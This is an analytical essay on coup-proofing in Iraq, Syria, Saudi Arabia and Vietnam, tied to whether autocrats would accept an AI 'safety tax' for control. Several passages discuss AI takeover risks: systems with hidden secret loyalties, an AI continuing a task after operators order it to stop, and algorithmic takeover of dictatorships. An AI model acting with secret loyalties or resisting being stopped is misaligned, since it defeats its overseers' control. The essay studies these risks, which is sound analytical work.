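# Coup-Proofing and the AI Safety Tax: Would Autocrats Give Up Capability for Control?

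## Coup-proofing, the AI safety tax and the argument that links them

A coup is the seizure of state power by a small group of armed insiders. Coup-proofing is the measures a regime takes to prevent its own military from carrying one out, such as putting the ruler's relatives in command of key units or keeping most tank brigades away from the capital. Political scientists have studied these measures closely in the Middle East and elsewhere, and many of them think the measures weaken armies, which then tend to fight worse than their numbers and equipment would suggest.

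AI safety researchers use the term "safety tax" for the capability, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe or controllable. An autocrat who builds or buys advanced AI may have to choose between a more capable system and a weaker one that he can control more surely, much as he does with his generals. Whether he would choose control, and whether competition with foreign rivals would stop him, depends a good deal on why rulers have accepted weaker armies to guard against coups.

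### Five ways to keep an army loyal

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counted fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in a bloodless coup in November 1970 and was still president when the article appeared. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know what rulers like Asad had learned. He started from Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook, *Coup d'État*, which describes a coup as a kind of infiltration in which plotters take over a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters need to act quickly and have everyone else accept the result. Preventing a coup therefore means arranging the state so that no small group can gain such leverage. Quinlivan found five elements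 of coup-proofing common to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria.

The most familiar method is to use special loyalties, filling the posts that matter in a coup with men of the ruler's own family, tribe or sect. The size of the group limits how far he can take this. Alawites, Asad's religious minority, made up about 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, the regime would have had 13.7 men for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000, but Northern Ireland during its conflict needed about 20. A minority of that size can therefore just about police a country, but it cannot also supply a large field army, so the ruler eventually has to arm people he does not trust. A single division needs some 10,000 lower-ranking troops, which requires a community of more than 70,000 even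 if every man of military age serves. Saddam Hussein's own tribe, at about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, was too small to fill one.

Rulers usually guard against coups by setting up armed forces outside the regular army that can resist it, which scholars call counterbalancing. A parallel force reports to the ruler without going through the defence ministry. It must be close, loyal and well armed enough to fight any disloyal units that could reach the palace, but it need not be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army in military cities on the country's edges and placed garrisons of the tribal National Guard between those cities and the capital. Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard also began as a force to protect the regime from the regular army.

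A force created to protect a ruler can also threaten him. In late 1983 Asad fell ill and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, four brigades that Asad had created to protect the regime and that were by then the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce his Republican Guard, and the two sides faced each other in the city for weeks until Rifaat backed down in a meeting with his brother. Having more than one parallel force seems to have saved Asad.

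Rulers create overlapping security agencies for the same reason. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, nearly overthrew the government despite poor organisation and little political support, because no other security chief was watching him. Iraq's agencies multiplied afterwards. Each one spied on the army and the other agencies, and reported directly to the leadership.

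Quinlivan's remaining elements are technical expertise in the regular army, a surprising inclusion, and money. Oil revenue paid for the guards, agencies and loyal tribes in Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Syria had less cash, so the regime rewarded its supporters with things like import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling.

### Where Syria sent its new tanks

Coup-proofing does not necessarily produce bad soldiers. Quinlivan thinks parallel units may be rather good, since they get better weapons, higher pay and longer training. The military is less effective when the state has to bring its best units to the decisive place and get them to work with the rest of its forces.

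When Syria re-equipped after its wars of 1973 and 1982, for example, it sent the new Soviet T-72s first to the Defence Companies and the Republican Guard, both stationed around Damascus. More T-72s then went to the 1st and 3rd Armoured Divisions. The 3rd had a reputation as the army's "anti-coup" division, and its commander was close to Asad. Syria upgraded the units on the line facing Israel last, with the older T-62s that these divisions had handed down. As a result, the troops most likely to meet an Israeli attack did not have the country's most modern tanks.

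The 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggests how such priorities can hurt an army in battle. Shortly before the war, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the offensive. Syria gave them to the 1st and 3rd Divisions and the Republican Guards. The three infantry divisions that made Syria's initial assault had surprise and a careful plan, but they fought in older vehicles. The Republican Guards joined later, as a single brigade in a battle between divisions, and seem to have lost much of their T-62 force in one attack on the third day.

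This is suggestive, but the Syrian command also had an ordinary military reason for holding those divisions back, since it planned to use them to exploit a breakthrough. Many armies with no fear of coups keep an armoured reserve. The later distribution of T-72s is clearer evidence because it was a standing order of priority, not a battle plan. The pattern is not universal, though. Quinlivan notes that Saudi Arabia, which had more money, routinely gave its regular frontline forces its best equipment.

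### Talmadge's four practices

Much of what makes an army good or bad is harder to observe than the number of tanks it has. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Talmadge (2016) focuses on four areas that almost every army has to manage for itself: promotions, training, command and information. She calls these military organisational practices, and in each area a regime can either help its army to fight or hinder it.

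| Area | In an army organised for war | In an army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | Officers rise on merit, and those who fail in war or in exercises lose their commands | Officers rise on loyalty and kinship, and proven skill in combat can end a career |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises, for small units and for large formations | Few and small exercises, often without live fire, and especially few near the capital |
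| Command | Field commanders decide a great deal, within a single clear chain | Headquarters decides even tactical matters, the ruler controls some units directly, and officers rotate often |
| Information | Reports move freely between units and up to political leaders | Officers have little contact across units, informers watch them, and bad news is dangerous to deliver |

Every entry in the right-hand column makes sense for a ruler who fears a coup. Promotions are one example. An officer who wins battles easily can probably organise a conspiracy too, and his men may follow him into it. Removing him makes the ruler safer, but it also lowers the quality of the people who plan campaigns, choose weapons and lead troops, so the army gets worse at everything else it does.

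Training exercises improve skills that officers could use against the government, and give them an excuse to move armed units into positions useful for a coup. If the ruler restricts exercises, his soldiers first attempt difficult manoeuvres in battle. This does the most damage in operations that combine infantry, armour and artillery, which units can only learn by practising together on a large scale.

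An officer with real authority over his unit could turn it against the ruler before anyone noticed. A ruler who fears this may withhold that authority, but his officers then have to ask permission to act while the enemy is moving. If he also gives orders to favoured units outside the normal chain of command, nobody can be sure who is in charge, and even small-unit tactics suffer.

The same is true of sharing information. Officers who meet to compare battlefield reports could also use the meeting to plot. But if they cannot meet, neighbouring units fail to coordinate or learn from each other's experience, and the ruler hears mostly what his subordinates think he wants to hear.

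The article mainly explains why regimes choose one set of practices or the other, and it deliberately leaves open how well either set works. Talmadge took up that question in her book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq to explain battlefield effectiveness, meaning how well an army turns its men and equipment into fighting power.

Talmadge argues that rulers weaken their armies even with an enemy on the border because a coup leaves them less time to react than a war does. A war seldom starts with a surprise attack that reaches the capital, so a ruler who has misjudged a foreign threat usually has some chance to adapt. Insurgencies and protests develop even more slowly. A coup is over in hours or days, too quickly for a ruler who underestimated it to correct the mistake. She therefore expects regimes to put coup prevention first in almost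 all cases, even when the foreign danger is serious. The general problem is the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which abler subordinates are more dangerous to the ruler.

The pressure to coup-proof should be strongest in personalist regimes, autocracies in which one person dominates both army and state and no institution can restrain him. A rival there needs to remove only one man, and perhaps his circle. Military dictatorships are nearly as exposed, since their leaders have already shown that a coup can succeed. A well-organised single-party state has much less to fear from its officers, and Talmadge points to China's performance in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as a sign that such states can risk having a capable army. She also expects leaders to be more afraid if their country has had recent coups or if the regime inherited its officer corps from a former ruler. She needs these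 outside indicators because nobody can observe a ruler's fear directly, so in most cases scholars infer the motive behind coup-proofing from a ruler's situation and behaviour.

### Does a frightened ruler want skilled officers?

The two accounts contradict each other on this point. Quinlivan holds that coup-proofed regimes foster technical skill and that this skill protects them. In his account, a trained officer considering a coup sees the parallel forces around the capital, assumes from his training that he may have to defeat them, and concludes that he needs several times their strength. He then has to recruit more units, which adds conspirators and messages between them, and every message gives the security agencies a chance to discover the plot. He also wants a detailed plan with every unit ready, which a conspiracy can hardly ever achieve. He therefore gives up or gets caught, whereas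 a less competent officer might have driven straight to the palace and hoped to succeed.

Talmadge argues that coup-fearing regimes often suppress military skill instead, because skill makes an army dangerous to them. She accepts that many rulers build counterweights, but doubts that a ruler who seriously fears a coup would stake his life on one, since even a very good parallel force might lose to a professional army. Stalin purged the officer corps even though his secret police had large armed forces.

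Quinlivan's evidence on this element is fairly thin, consisting mostly of the cadet academies and staff colleges that all three of his states set up. Attendance at these schools does not show that officers ever manoeuvred a division, and Quinlivan reports that the Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel on training flights to limit their range. These rulers may have wanted officers who could calculate the odds of a coup but had little practice in overcoming them, in which case the two accounts are closer than they look. That would still not explain Talmadge's stronger claim that some regimes punish officers for proven ability. Her examples come from a wider range of countries, including Argentina under its junta of 1976–1983 and the Soviet Union in 1937–1941.

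The disagreement matters for any comparison with AI. If Quinlivan is right, a ruler can keep a capable servant and surround it with guards, which mainly limits where and how he can use it, whereas Talmadge's account implies that he makes the servant itself less capable.

### The safety tax

AI researchers use "alignment tax" and "safety tax" more or less interchangeably. They call a system aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend, and the tax is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry by markovial and Dakara, includes extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

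The idea is a little older than the phrase "alignment tax". Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an aligned system needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always take the fastest route. *Aligning adds time*, a version of the claim that readers could vote on, proposed that a project that hurries but stays careful enough to have more than a 25 percent chance of success would need at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner. The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, in which he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is competent, which is very nearly the loyalty–competence trade-off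 that rulers face with their generals.

There is less agreement on how to measure the tax. A forum essay, *safety tax functions*, suggests comparing the work spent on safety with the work spent on capability, in dollars or researcher-months. It also separates problems that developers solve once from problems that need continuing investment. Coup-proofing plainly needs continuing investment, as it did under Asad.

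AI safety writers have also borrowed the term "coup-proofing". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses it for arrangements in which AI systems monitor and report on one another, so that they cannot easily act together to seize control.

"Control" of AI can mean two things. Controllability is the degree to which those in charge of a system can direct, correct and stop it. If it fails completely, the result is loss of control, where the system acts against their will and they cannot stop it. Content control restricts what the system may say, for instance about the ruler. A chatbot could refuse every forbidden topic and still, when given access to a computer network, continue a task after its operators had told it to stop. The reverse is also possible, since a chatbot that stops whenever asked could still insult the president. The military equivalent of content control is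 a ban on officers criticising the government. A ruler learns very little from such a ban about whether the tanks will turn back when he orders them to. Similarly, a government's willingness to give up capability for censorship is weak evidence that it would do so for controllability.

### The argument by analogy

The argument that connects the army to AI has four steps:

1. Many autocrats gave up military power in exchange for loyalty.
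2. They did so because an able army could have removed them.
3. Capable AI could remove a ruler too.
4. Autocrats will therefore accept less capable AI in exchange for reliable control, unless rivalry prevents it.

Rivalry here means pressure from a foreign competitor, military or technological, that makes lost capability costly.

Quinlivan and Talmadge have both published the military half of the argument. Whatever their differences on details, both argue that rulers sacrificed fighting power to protect themselves from their armies.

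Some writers also argue that AI could threaten a ruler. In an interview for Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. This implies that it would have fewer people to get past in a dictatorship, which is close to Talmadge's point about personalist regimes and human plotters. The usual threats may not work on an AI either. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his book, says, "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns of systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such a system would not need aims of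 its own, because it would be working for somebody else, as soldiers in a coup generally are.

The fourth step is a reconstruction. Quinlivan and Talmadge were writing about armies, and applying their findings to AI means assuming that rulers will recognise the similarity and respond in the same way. Several writers give reasons to doubt this. Harari himself, according to CleanTechnica (2024), thinks that a paranoid dictator might hand unlimited power to a fallible AI, which is roughly the opposite of coup-proofing. The Forethought report observes that even dictators depend on other people to stay in power, and that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. A forum essay, *The alignment trap*, traces Stalin's paranoia to the real difficulty of being certain of any human subordinate. A ruler who sees AI as the cure for disloyal generals may want as much of it as he can get. He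 would still care about controllability, perhaps intensely, but because it would let him use a powerful system, and he might not expect to give up any capability for it.

The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the usual objection to a large safety tax, which is that a developer who accepts it loses out to a rival who does not. It replies that developers could reserve very safe, high-tax systems for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which would keep the total tax small. A ruler might likewise limit only the systems that could threaten him. Coup-proofing can also be selective, and Talmadge found that practices sometimes differed between units of the same army.

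Talmadge concludes that even very pressing foreign threats override a ruler's fear of coups slowly and partially, if at all. This follows from her point that a ruler can recover from losing ground abroad but not from a coup. By the same reasoning, a ruler would keep accepting the AI safety tax despite foreign rivalry only if he could also survive falling behind in AI for a while. In the military cases, the calculation changed when a foreign enemy threatened the ruler himself. As the Second World War went on and Germany became the greatest danger to Stalin's rule, he pushed the Red Army back towards the practices of an army organised for war, and with Allied aid its performance improved somewhat.

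## Iraq under Saddam Hussein, 1979–2003

Saddam Hussein loosened his hold on the Iraqi army when a foreign enemy threatened his rule, and tightened it again once the danger had passed. Iraq is a good test of how rivalry affects coup-proofing because he was president throughout, from July 1979 until an American-led invasion removed him in 2003. A change of ruler therefore cannot explain why his army fought badly for most of six years, then much better, and then badly again.

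Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that Saddam changed his practices because his view of the threats around him had changed. She had already examined the evidence in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), using tapes and documents from Saddam's government and other scholars' interviews with his generals. Nobody made the tapes to defend a reputation, though the officers on them were speaking to Saddam, who might have them shot. The interviews need more care. Woods, Murray and colleagues (2010), who questioned five senior Iraqi officers in 2009 for *Project 1946*, warn that such witnesses have selective memories. All five officers thought Saddam had been a disaster for Iraq, which may well be true, but generals who lost battles also have a reason to blame him.

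### The pet tiger

Iraqi officers carried out their first coup in 1936 and six more by 1941. McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, counts ten successful or attempted coups in the decade before July 1968, when the Baath Party took power in a coup that Saddam helped lead. The party needed sympathetic officers to succeed, but it got rid of them within two weeks. Saddam personally escorted one of the ruling generals out at gunpoint, and the general was made ambassador to Morocco.

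Saddam had no military background, having failed the entrance examination for the Baghdad Military Academy. According to one of his generals, he considered the army the only force able to conspire against him and said it was "like a pet tiger". Soon after becoming president in 1979, he announced that he had discovered a Syrian plot. Security officers arrested the supposed plotters at a meeting of senior party officials, and Saddam gave the remaining officials handguns and made them take part in the executions.

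By 1980 Saddam had built up the Popular Army, a party militia, to 250,000 men as a counterweight to the 200,000 regular ground troops. The Republican Guard, which had two brigades in the early years of the war with Iran, protected him in Baghdad. The regular army had very little practice fighting another state. One of its few military duties before the war was attacking Kurdish villages, most of them undefended.

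### How the army worked before 1986

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Iran should have been a weak opponent. *Lessons Learned* (Pelletiere and Johnson, 1991) estimates that Iran's revolutionary government had purged its army down to about 150,000 men, only half of them available to fight. Iraq also had far more modern weapons. But Iraq had organised its own army's promotions, training, command and information (Talmadge's four areas) to prevent coups.

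One general recalled that the party's early rule for choosing officers had been "better a good soldier than a good Ba'thist", and that the regime later reversed it. Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. On a tape from December 1980, three months into the war with Iran, a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed promotion to brigade commander only because he did not belong to the party. Everyone in the room agreed that the officer was good, but they discussed at length whether they could trust him before Saddam approved the promotion.

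The shortage of good officers persisted for years. In a 1984 recording, Saddam wonders about bringing generals out of retirement to lead companies, units of perhaps a hundred men, because his junior officers are so poor.

Saddam had also restricted training. Few officers went to the Soviet Union to learn how to use the weapons Iraq bought there, because he feared they would return as communists. Popular Army soldiers got about two months of instruction, mostly with small arms. Saddam later regretted some of this. In a conversation that probably dates from the mid-1980s, he told his officers that if anyone deserved blame, it was for not training the army before the war. As late as July 1984, a brigadier published an article in an Iraqi military journal explaining that training was essential.

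Saddam and a small circle in Baghdad made most battlefield decisions themselves. He asked for details about individual brigades and sometimes platoons. *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) reports that he even specified the size of trenches. He forbade units to retreat unless the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio, and later created a Punishment Corps behind the lines to enforce the order. The Popular Army and the Guard were outside the defence ministry's chain of command. Saddam also moved officers often so that they would not grow close to their men.

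The intelligence services mainly watched Iraqis. Saddam once settled an argument among his generals about a report by telling them that an intelligence officer had been eavesdropping on their corps. According to a military intelligence document from early 1981, Iraqis were so used to surveillance that they would not help the service collect information on Iran. The proposed remedy was to convince them that the service's job was to watch the enemy. Commanders who had suffered heavy losses often hid them for fear of execution, and so received no reinforcements. Senior officers later said that they often learned what was happening at the front from the news media before they heard it from their own subordinates.

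These practices visibly weakened the invasion. An Iraqi general quoted by Bharadvaj and Woods remembered one division advancing along each road, with no main line of attack. Baghdad ordered the army into cities when it could have cut highways and seized oil fields, and the street fighting wore the troops out. Some air force units believed they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the war, so their aircraft carried the wrong bombs and fuel loads. In one place, the Iranians opened a river's sluice gates and flooded 150 Iraqi tanks up to their turrets. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of the territory it had lost, and in July it invaded Iraq.

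Saddam responded to these defeats by removing the Popular Army's worst commanders and beginning to promote some men who had fought well, whether or not they belonged to the party. He apparently had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. He also started choosing Guard commanders from the army's best armoured battalions instead of appointing relatives. In 1983 he dismissed the security chief who ran the network of spies in the armed forces. But training and command barely changed, and one general thought that even in 1986 many Guard commanders were brave but incompetent.

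### Fao and Mehran

On the night of 9 February 1986, during a violent storm, Iran attacked southern Iraq in three places. Two of the attacks were near Basra, the country's second city. In the third, Iranian forces crossed to the Fao peninsula, a marshy strip of land that gave Iraq its access to the Persian Gulf. From there Iran could threaten Basra from the south, as well as Iraq's supply routes through Kuwait.

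The Iraqi Seventh Corps, defending Fao, panicked and fled, leaving much of its equipment behind. Iraqi commanders thought the Iranian landing was a diversion from a main attack on Basra and waited 48 hours before sending the Third Corps south. By then, McMahon writes, more than 30,000 Iranians held the peninsula. Saddam sent the Republican Guard from Baghdad. It lost heavily because it had to advance along a road within range of the Iranian guns. It stopped the Iranians from going further but could not retake Fao.

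Saddam wanted a quick victory to make up for the loss. On 10 May his army captured Mehran, a nearly deserted Iranian border town about 106 miles from Baghdad, and he offered to exchange it for Fao. Iran refused. The Iraqis had not taken the high ground around the town, partly because Saddam was reluctant to risk his elite troops there. In early July the Iranians attacked from those heights and drove the Iraqis back across the border.

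### What Saddam gave his generals

When Saddam met his generals in July 1986 and March 1987, they argued that Iraq would never win by staying on the defensive and could not attack successfully under the existing system. The defence minister told him in 1986 that giving a man a weapon and two weeks of training did not make him a soldier. At the March meeting, a commander very carefully asked for a month or six weeks to train each battalion.

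By the main change in July 1986, the war had lasted nearly six years, about three-quarters of its eventual length. Talmadge reports at least 105,000 Iraqis killed and 400,000 wounded over the whole war, in a country that had about 3 million men aged 15 to 49 when the war began. She puts Iran's battlefield deaths at 200,000 to 220,000. Other estimates of the total dead are far higher, including one cited by McMahon of between 500,000 and a million. Nobody seems to have precisely separated the casualties before July 1986 from those after.

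Saddam could see on a map that Iran was occupying his territory. An autocrat who waited as long to loosen his control over AI might get less warning.

Saddam changed all four practices, mainly in the Republican Guard. He appointed a commander known for his courage and achievements in battle, removed incompetent officers who were friends or relatives, and searched the rest of the army for outstanding men to transfer. To find recruits, the government closed the universities and sent students into the Guard. McMahon points out that the students offered both ability and loyalty. They might learn complicated operations quickly, and they came from families that had done well under the Baath Party, since university admission had depended heavily on connections to the regime.

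The Guard had two brigades early in the war. According to McMahon, it grew to 16, and then to 25 after it helped defend Basra in 1987. Talmadge cites another count of 28 by the end of the war. The expansion does not appear in some contemporary reference works because they counted only divisions. They listed a single Guard division throughout, but an Iraqi division could have as many as ten brigades.

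Saddam pulled Guard units out of the front line and retrained them at every level from squad to corps. They practised on full-size copies of Iranian positions, at firing ranges that one general remembered as open 24 hours a day. The work was so hard that many officers no longer wanted to join, and Saddam raised their pay and benefits. Several of the regular army's armoured and mechanised divisions also got extra training.

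He also let field commanders make more of their own decisions. He withdrew many of the political officers, reduced the authority of the rest and stopped moving commanders around. Guard officers formed a working general staff, and the army, air force and other services could communicate more freely. Pelletiere and Johnson also date the change to 1986, when they think Saddam gave up much of his operational control.

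The results came quickly. In early 1987 Iran launched its largest attack of the war, Karbala-Five, against Basra. The Iranians pushed back the regular army, but the Guard counterattacked and defeated them. In 1988 Iraq launched the first of five offensives and retook Fao in 36 hours, after failing for two years to recover it. The Guard supplied about 60 percent of the troops, and the Seventh Corps, which had fled Fao in 1986, also took a large part. By August Iraq had regained nearly all the territory it had lost since 1982, and Iran accepted a ceasefire on much the same terms Iraq had offered six years earlier.

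The improvement had limits. The offensives were heavily scripted and rehearsed, and Pelletiere and Johnson thought the Iraqis could keep up a deep attack for only about a week. The Iraqis preferred to attack with far more men than the defenders and a great deal of artillery. Even so, an army that had struggled to coordinate two corps in 1986 was carrying out large combined operations two years later.

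### Did looser control win the battles?

Iraq had other advantages in 1988, and any of them might account for some of its success. The most notorious was chemical weapons. Iraq had used them since about 1983 without breaking the stalemate, so having them was clearly not enough. Pelletiere and Johnson think the Iraqis learned to use them well, against Iranian artillery, supplies and headquarters. Doing that in the middle of an attack requires good planning and communication, so the new practices may explain some of the apparent effect of chemical weapons.

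Foreign arms are also a poor explanation for the timing of Iraq's improvement. Iraq imported nearly $42 billion worth of weapons during the war and Iran about $11 billion, but Iraq was already the better armed side when it was losing. Foreign money and weapons probably kept Iraq in the war. Bharadvaj and Woods credit foreign support more than military professionalism for Iraq's ability to hold out against the Iranian invasion. That seems plausible for the long defence after 1982, but it does not explain why Iraqi attacks began to succeed.

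Intelligence is harder to dismiss. The United States gave Iraq some tactical intelligence, and Iraqi generals told Woods and colleagues that their own intelligence service improved during the war. Troops need intelligence about an enemy position before they can rehearse on a copy of it.

Iranian exhaustion may be the most serious rival explanation. Iran relied on mass attacks by lightly armed, poorly trained volunteers and lost enormous numbers of them. Pelletiere and Johnson consider Karbala-Five the decisive battle of the war and believe Iran was finished as a military power in the Gulf after it. If they are right, the offensives of 1988 hit an enemy that was already beaten, and their speed exaggerates how good the Iraqi army had become.

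Talmadge's best answer is a comparison within the Iraqi army. After 1986 the Guard fought noticeably better than other Iraqi units, although they served the same state and faced the same tired Iranians. This is good evidence that something about the Guard mattered, but we can't tell exactly how much the four practices contributed, because the Guard also had newer tanks, better supplies and better educated recruits. The most reasonable reading is that looser control let Iraq use advantages it had held for years but had been unable to exploit.

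### What he kept for himself

Saddam never gave the whole army the freedom he gave the Guard. The Guard, the Popular Army and the regular army kept separate chains of command, and his cousin Adnan Khayrallah had operational control over the rebuilt forces. The Guard's senior officers were still overwhelmingly Sunni Arabs from Saddam's home region of Tikrit. Outside the armed forces, he tightened his grip on the state and dismissed or transferred officials who were not relatives or old associates.

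Saddam had always been careful about risking the units that protected him. After the Guard helped capture the Iranian city of Khorramshahr in 1980, he quickly brought it home. For much of the war he kept it in or near Baghdad and sent it out only when the regular army was in trouble. When he finally made it the main attacking force, it could no longer serve as his palace guard, so he created the Special Republican Guard. The new unit stayed in Baghdad and took most of its first soldiers from the original Guard. Talmadge and McMahon both place its creation during the expansion of 1986–1987, which would mean it was not a response to the defeat of 1991.

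McMahon interprets this differently from Talmadge. He sees loyalty and limits on military power as substitutes. A ruler who can fill a force with men who would lose out if he fell has less need to keep it weak, so he can train it, arm it and let it make decisions. On this view, Saddam could empower the Guard because he had chosen its members for their ties to the regime, while most soldiers in the regular army were Shia, whom he trusted much less.

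McMahon's account explains well which part of the army Saddam chose to improve. It explains the timing less well, since the Guard had also been loyal in 1980, and it does not explain why he immediately built a second guard to protect himself from the first. He seems to have thought that a Guard with good officers, regular exercises and its own general staff was more dangerous than the old one, even though many of its members came from the same families. In McMahon's account, a ruler can have a force that is both able and safe, but Saddam behaved as if he could improve each only somewhat.

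### After the war with Iran

As soon as the war ended, Saddam removed much of the Guard leadership that had won it. One general complained that Saddam dismissed heroes who had survived the fighting, on one accusation or another. The Guard lost its most successful commanders, though it kept its good equipment and remained Iraq's strongest force.

This reversal suggests that Saddam had loosened control because Iran was trying to overthrow him. He got rid of the officers who had just shown him how to win once Iran was no longer trying to do so, which fits Talmadge's view that the balance of threats guided him. Learning may also have played a part. Before the war he seems to have believed that Iraq could win if it bought the right weapons, almost whatever else it did, and in the middle of the war he discovered how much his restrictions were hurting Iraq's army. The Institute for Defense Analyses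 (2015) likewise argues that the length of the war and its casualties forced both sides to learn. But he had not forgotten those lessons in August 1988, so if ignorance had been the only problem, he would have had every reason to keep those officers.

Talmadge's explanation also has trouble accounting for the timing. Iran's leaders said publicly in 1981 that they meant to remove Saddam, and their army entered Iraq in 1982, so he had good reason to fear Iran four years before he made the main changes. Talmadge agrees that the foreign threat alone would predict much earlier reform, and therefore emphasizes what Saddam believed. He may have felt safer at home by 1986. He had survived five assassination attempts in 1981 and two in 1982, but she records only one more during the war, in 1987. The loss of Fao could then have made Iran seem the greater danger.

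Saddam's recorded arguments with his generals make his beliefs easier to judge than those of most rulers, but they are better evidence of how the generals persuaded him than of how much he feared a coup in any given year. Iran's example shows that not every ruler responds in the same way. Its leaders were fighting the same war, and Iraq had invaded them first, yet they kept choosing officers for their religion and politics, and grew more restrictive as the war continued. Talmadge's explanation fits both governments in hindsight, but in 1980 it would have been much harder to predict which of them would change.

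In August 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, to which Iraq owed money from the war with Iran. Iraq could not pay its debts or maintain an army of a million men. An American-led coalition drove him out early in 1991. Some Iraqi units surrendered as soon as they met the enemy, while others fought. Talmadge blames the controls that Saddam had restored for making the army ineffective again. Those controls surely did harm, but the coalition was also far stronger than Iran. In a study published in 1991, Pelletiere and Johnson called the Iraqis "superb on the defense" but noted that they had never faced an efficient air force.

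Many foreign observers expected Iraqi officers to overthrow Saddam after he lost Kuwait and much of his army, but the officers did not. Quinlivan considers regimes of this kind surprisingly resilient when they lose wars, and Saddam was still in power when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. Coup-proofing had contributed to Saddam's losses, but it had achieved his aim of staying in office.

Surviving his defeat in 1991 also gave Saddam little reason to reform the army again. The coalition had stopped that year after freeing Kuwait, but in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove him. His large army collapsed much faster than outsiders had expected, and the invaders took Baghdad within weeks.

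## North and South Vietnam, 1954–1975

Saddam Hussein weakened his army because he feared it. Some autocrats have much less to fear from their officers, and North and South Vietnam show how much difference this can make. In 1954 a conference at Geneva divided Vietnam, a former French colony, in two. Ho Chi Minh's communists governed the North from Hanoi. Ngo Dinh Diem, an anti-communist with American backing, soon took charge of the South in Saigon. The communists wanted to rule the whole country, and the struggle lasted until northern troops entered Saigon in 1975.

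Talmadge chose the pair because the two states were about the same size, had similar populations, and were both poor, rural and newly independent. The North was more autocratic, so it should have had the worse army if autocracy alone made armies ineffective. On the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (complete democracy), the North scored between −9 and −7 during the war. The South scored −3 in every year that has a score.

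### Two signs that a ruler fears his army

If scholars infer a ruler's fear from his coup-proofing, they can't then use the fear to explain the coup-proofing. Talmadge therefore looks for signs visible in advance. One is whether the regime has strong institutions, such as a working bureaucracy, an organised party and accepted ways of settling disputes and choosing a successor.

The other sign is a history of conflict between the rulers and the army. Besides past coups and inherited officers, she looks for officers who come from a different part of society or openly defy the ruler, and for civilians who would welcome a military takeover.

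South Vietnam did badly on both. Diem took over a state with almost no working national institutions, and he kept power for himself and a few close associates. Many of his officers had served in the colonial army, which he had opposed. In September 1954 the chief of the general staff, a French citizen whom the French had appointed, announced that he needed only to pick up the telephone to start a coup. American pressure forced him into exile. Diem survived an assassination attempt in 1957 and a coup attempt in 1960, and two air force pilots bombed his palace in 1962. In November 1963 his own officers overthrew and killed him. The government changed at least seven more times by 1965, five times through coups. The two officers who ended up in power, Nguyen Van Thieu and Nguyen Cao Ky, had plotted coups themselves, and Thieu gradually became dominant.

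In the North, the Communist Party had built the army, and many senior men held both party and military posts. Vo Nguyen Giap, the North's most famous general, held six such posts, including a seat on the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The Politburo's membership changed only twice between 1946 and 1975, both times because a member had died. A botched land reform set off a rural rebellion in the mid-1950s, and the party savagely purged its own organisation. But the army had never attempted a coup, and American intelligence analysts concluded in 1959 that the regime faced no significant internal threat.

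The first indicator needs some care because Stalin also ruled a one-party state, yet Talmadge lists the Soviet army of 1937–1941 among those organised to prevent coups. A large party does not make a ruler feel safe if he has broken its power to restrain him. In Hanoi, perhaps a dozen men shared control of the armed forces, so the party did not simply serve one man.

### Why Saigon worried about its officers first

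South Vietnam faced an enemy that meant to abolish it, so its leaders had strong reason to want a good army. Talmadge's reasoning implies they would still guard against coups first, because a ruler can recover from misjudging a war but not from misjudging a coup. Whoever moves first in a coup may win everything, so a ruler has to stop one before it starts.

Diem's death shows why a ruler might reason this way, but the fall of Saigon shows the weakness of the reasoning. South Vietnam lost in 1975 to an enemy that it had been fighting in some form for about twenty years and that attacked along its usual routes. Its leaders had plenty of time to improve the army but mostly did not do so. In any given year it may have been sensible to deal with the officers first and the North later, but a ruler who makes that choice every year never prepares the army to fight the North.

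### How Diem and Thieu ran the army

South Vietnamese joked that an officer needed to be loyal to Diem, share his Catholic faith, come from central Vietnam like his family, and belong to the Can Lao, a secret party led by his brother. Skill could be a disadvantage. In 1957, the head of the American military mission observed that efficient officers were losing their jobs.

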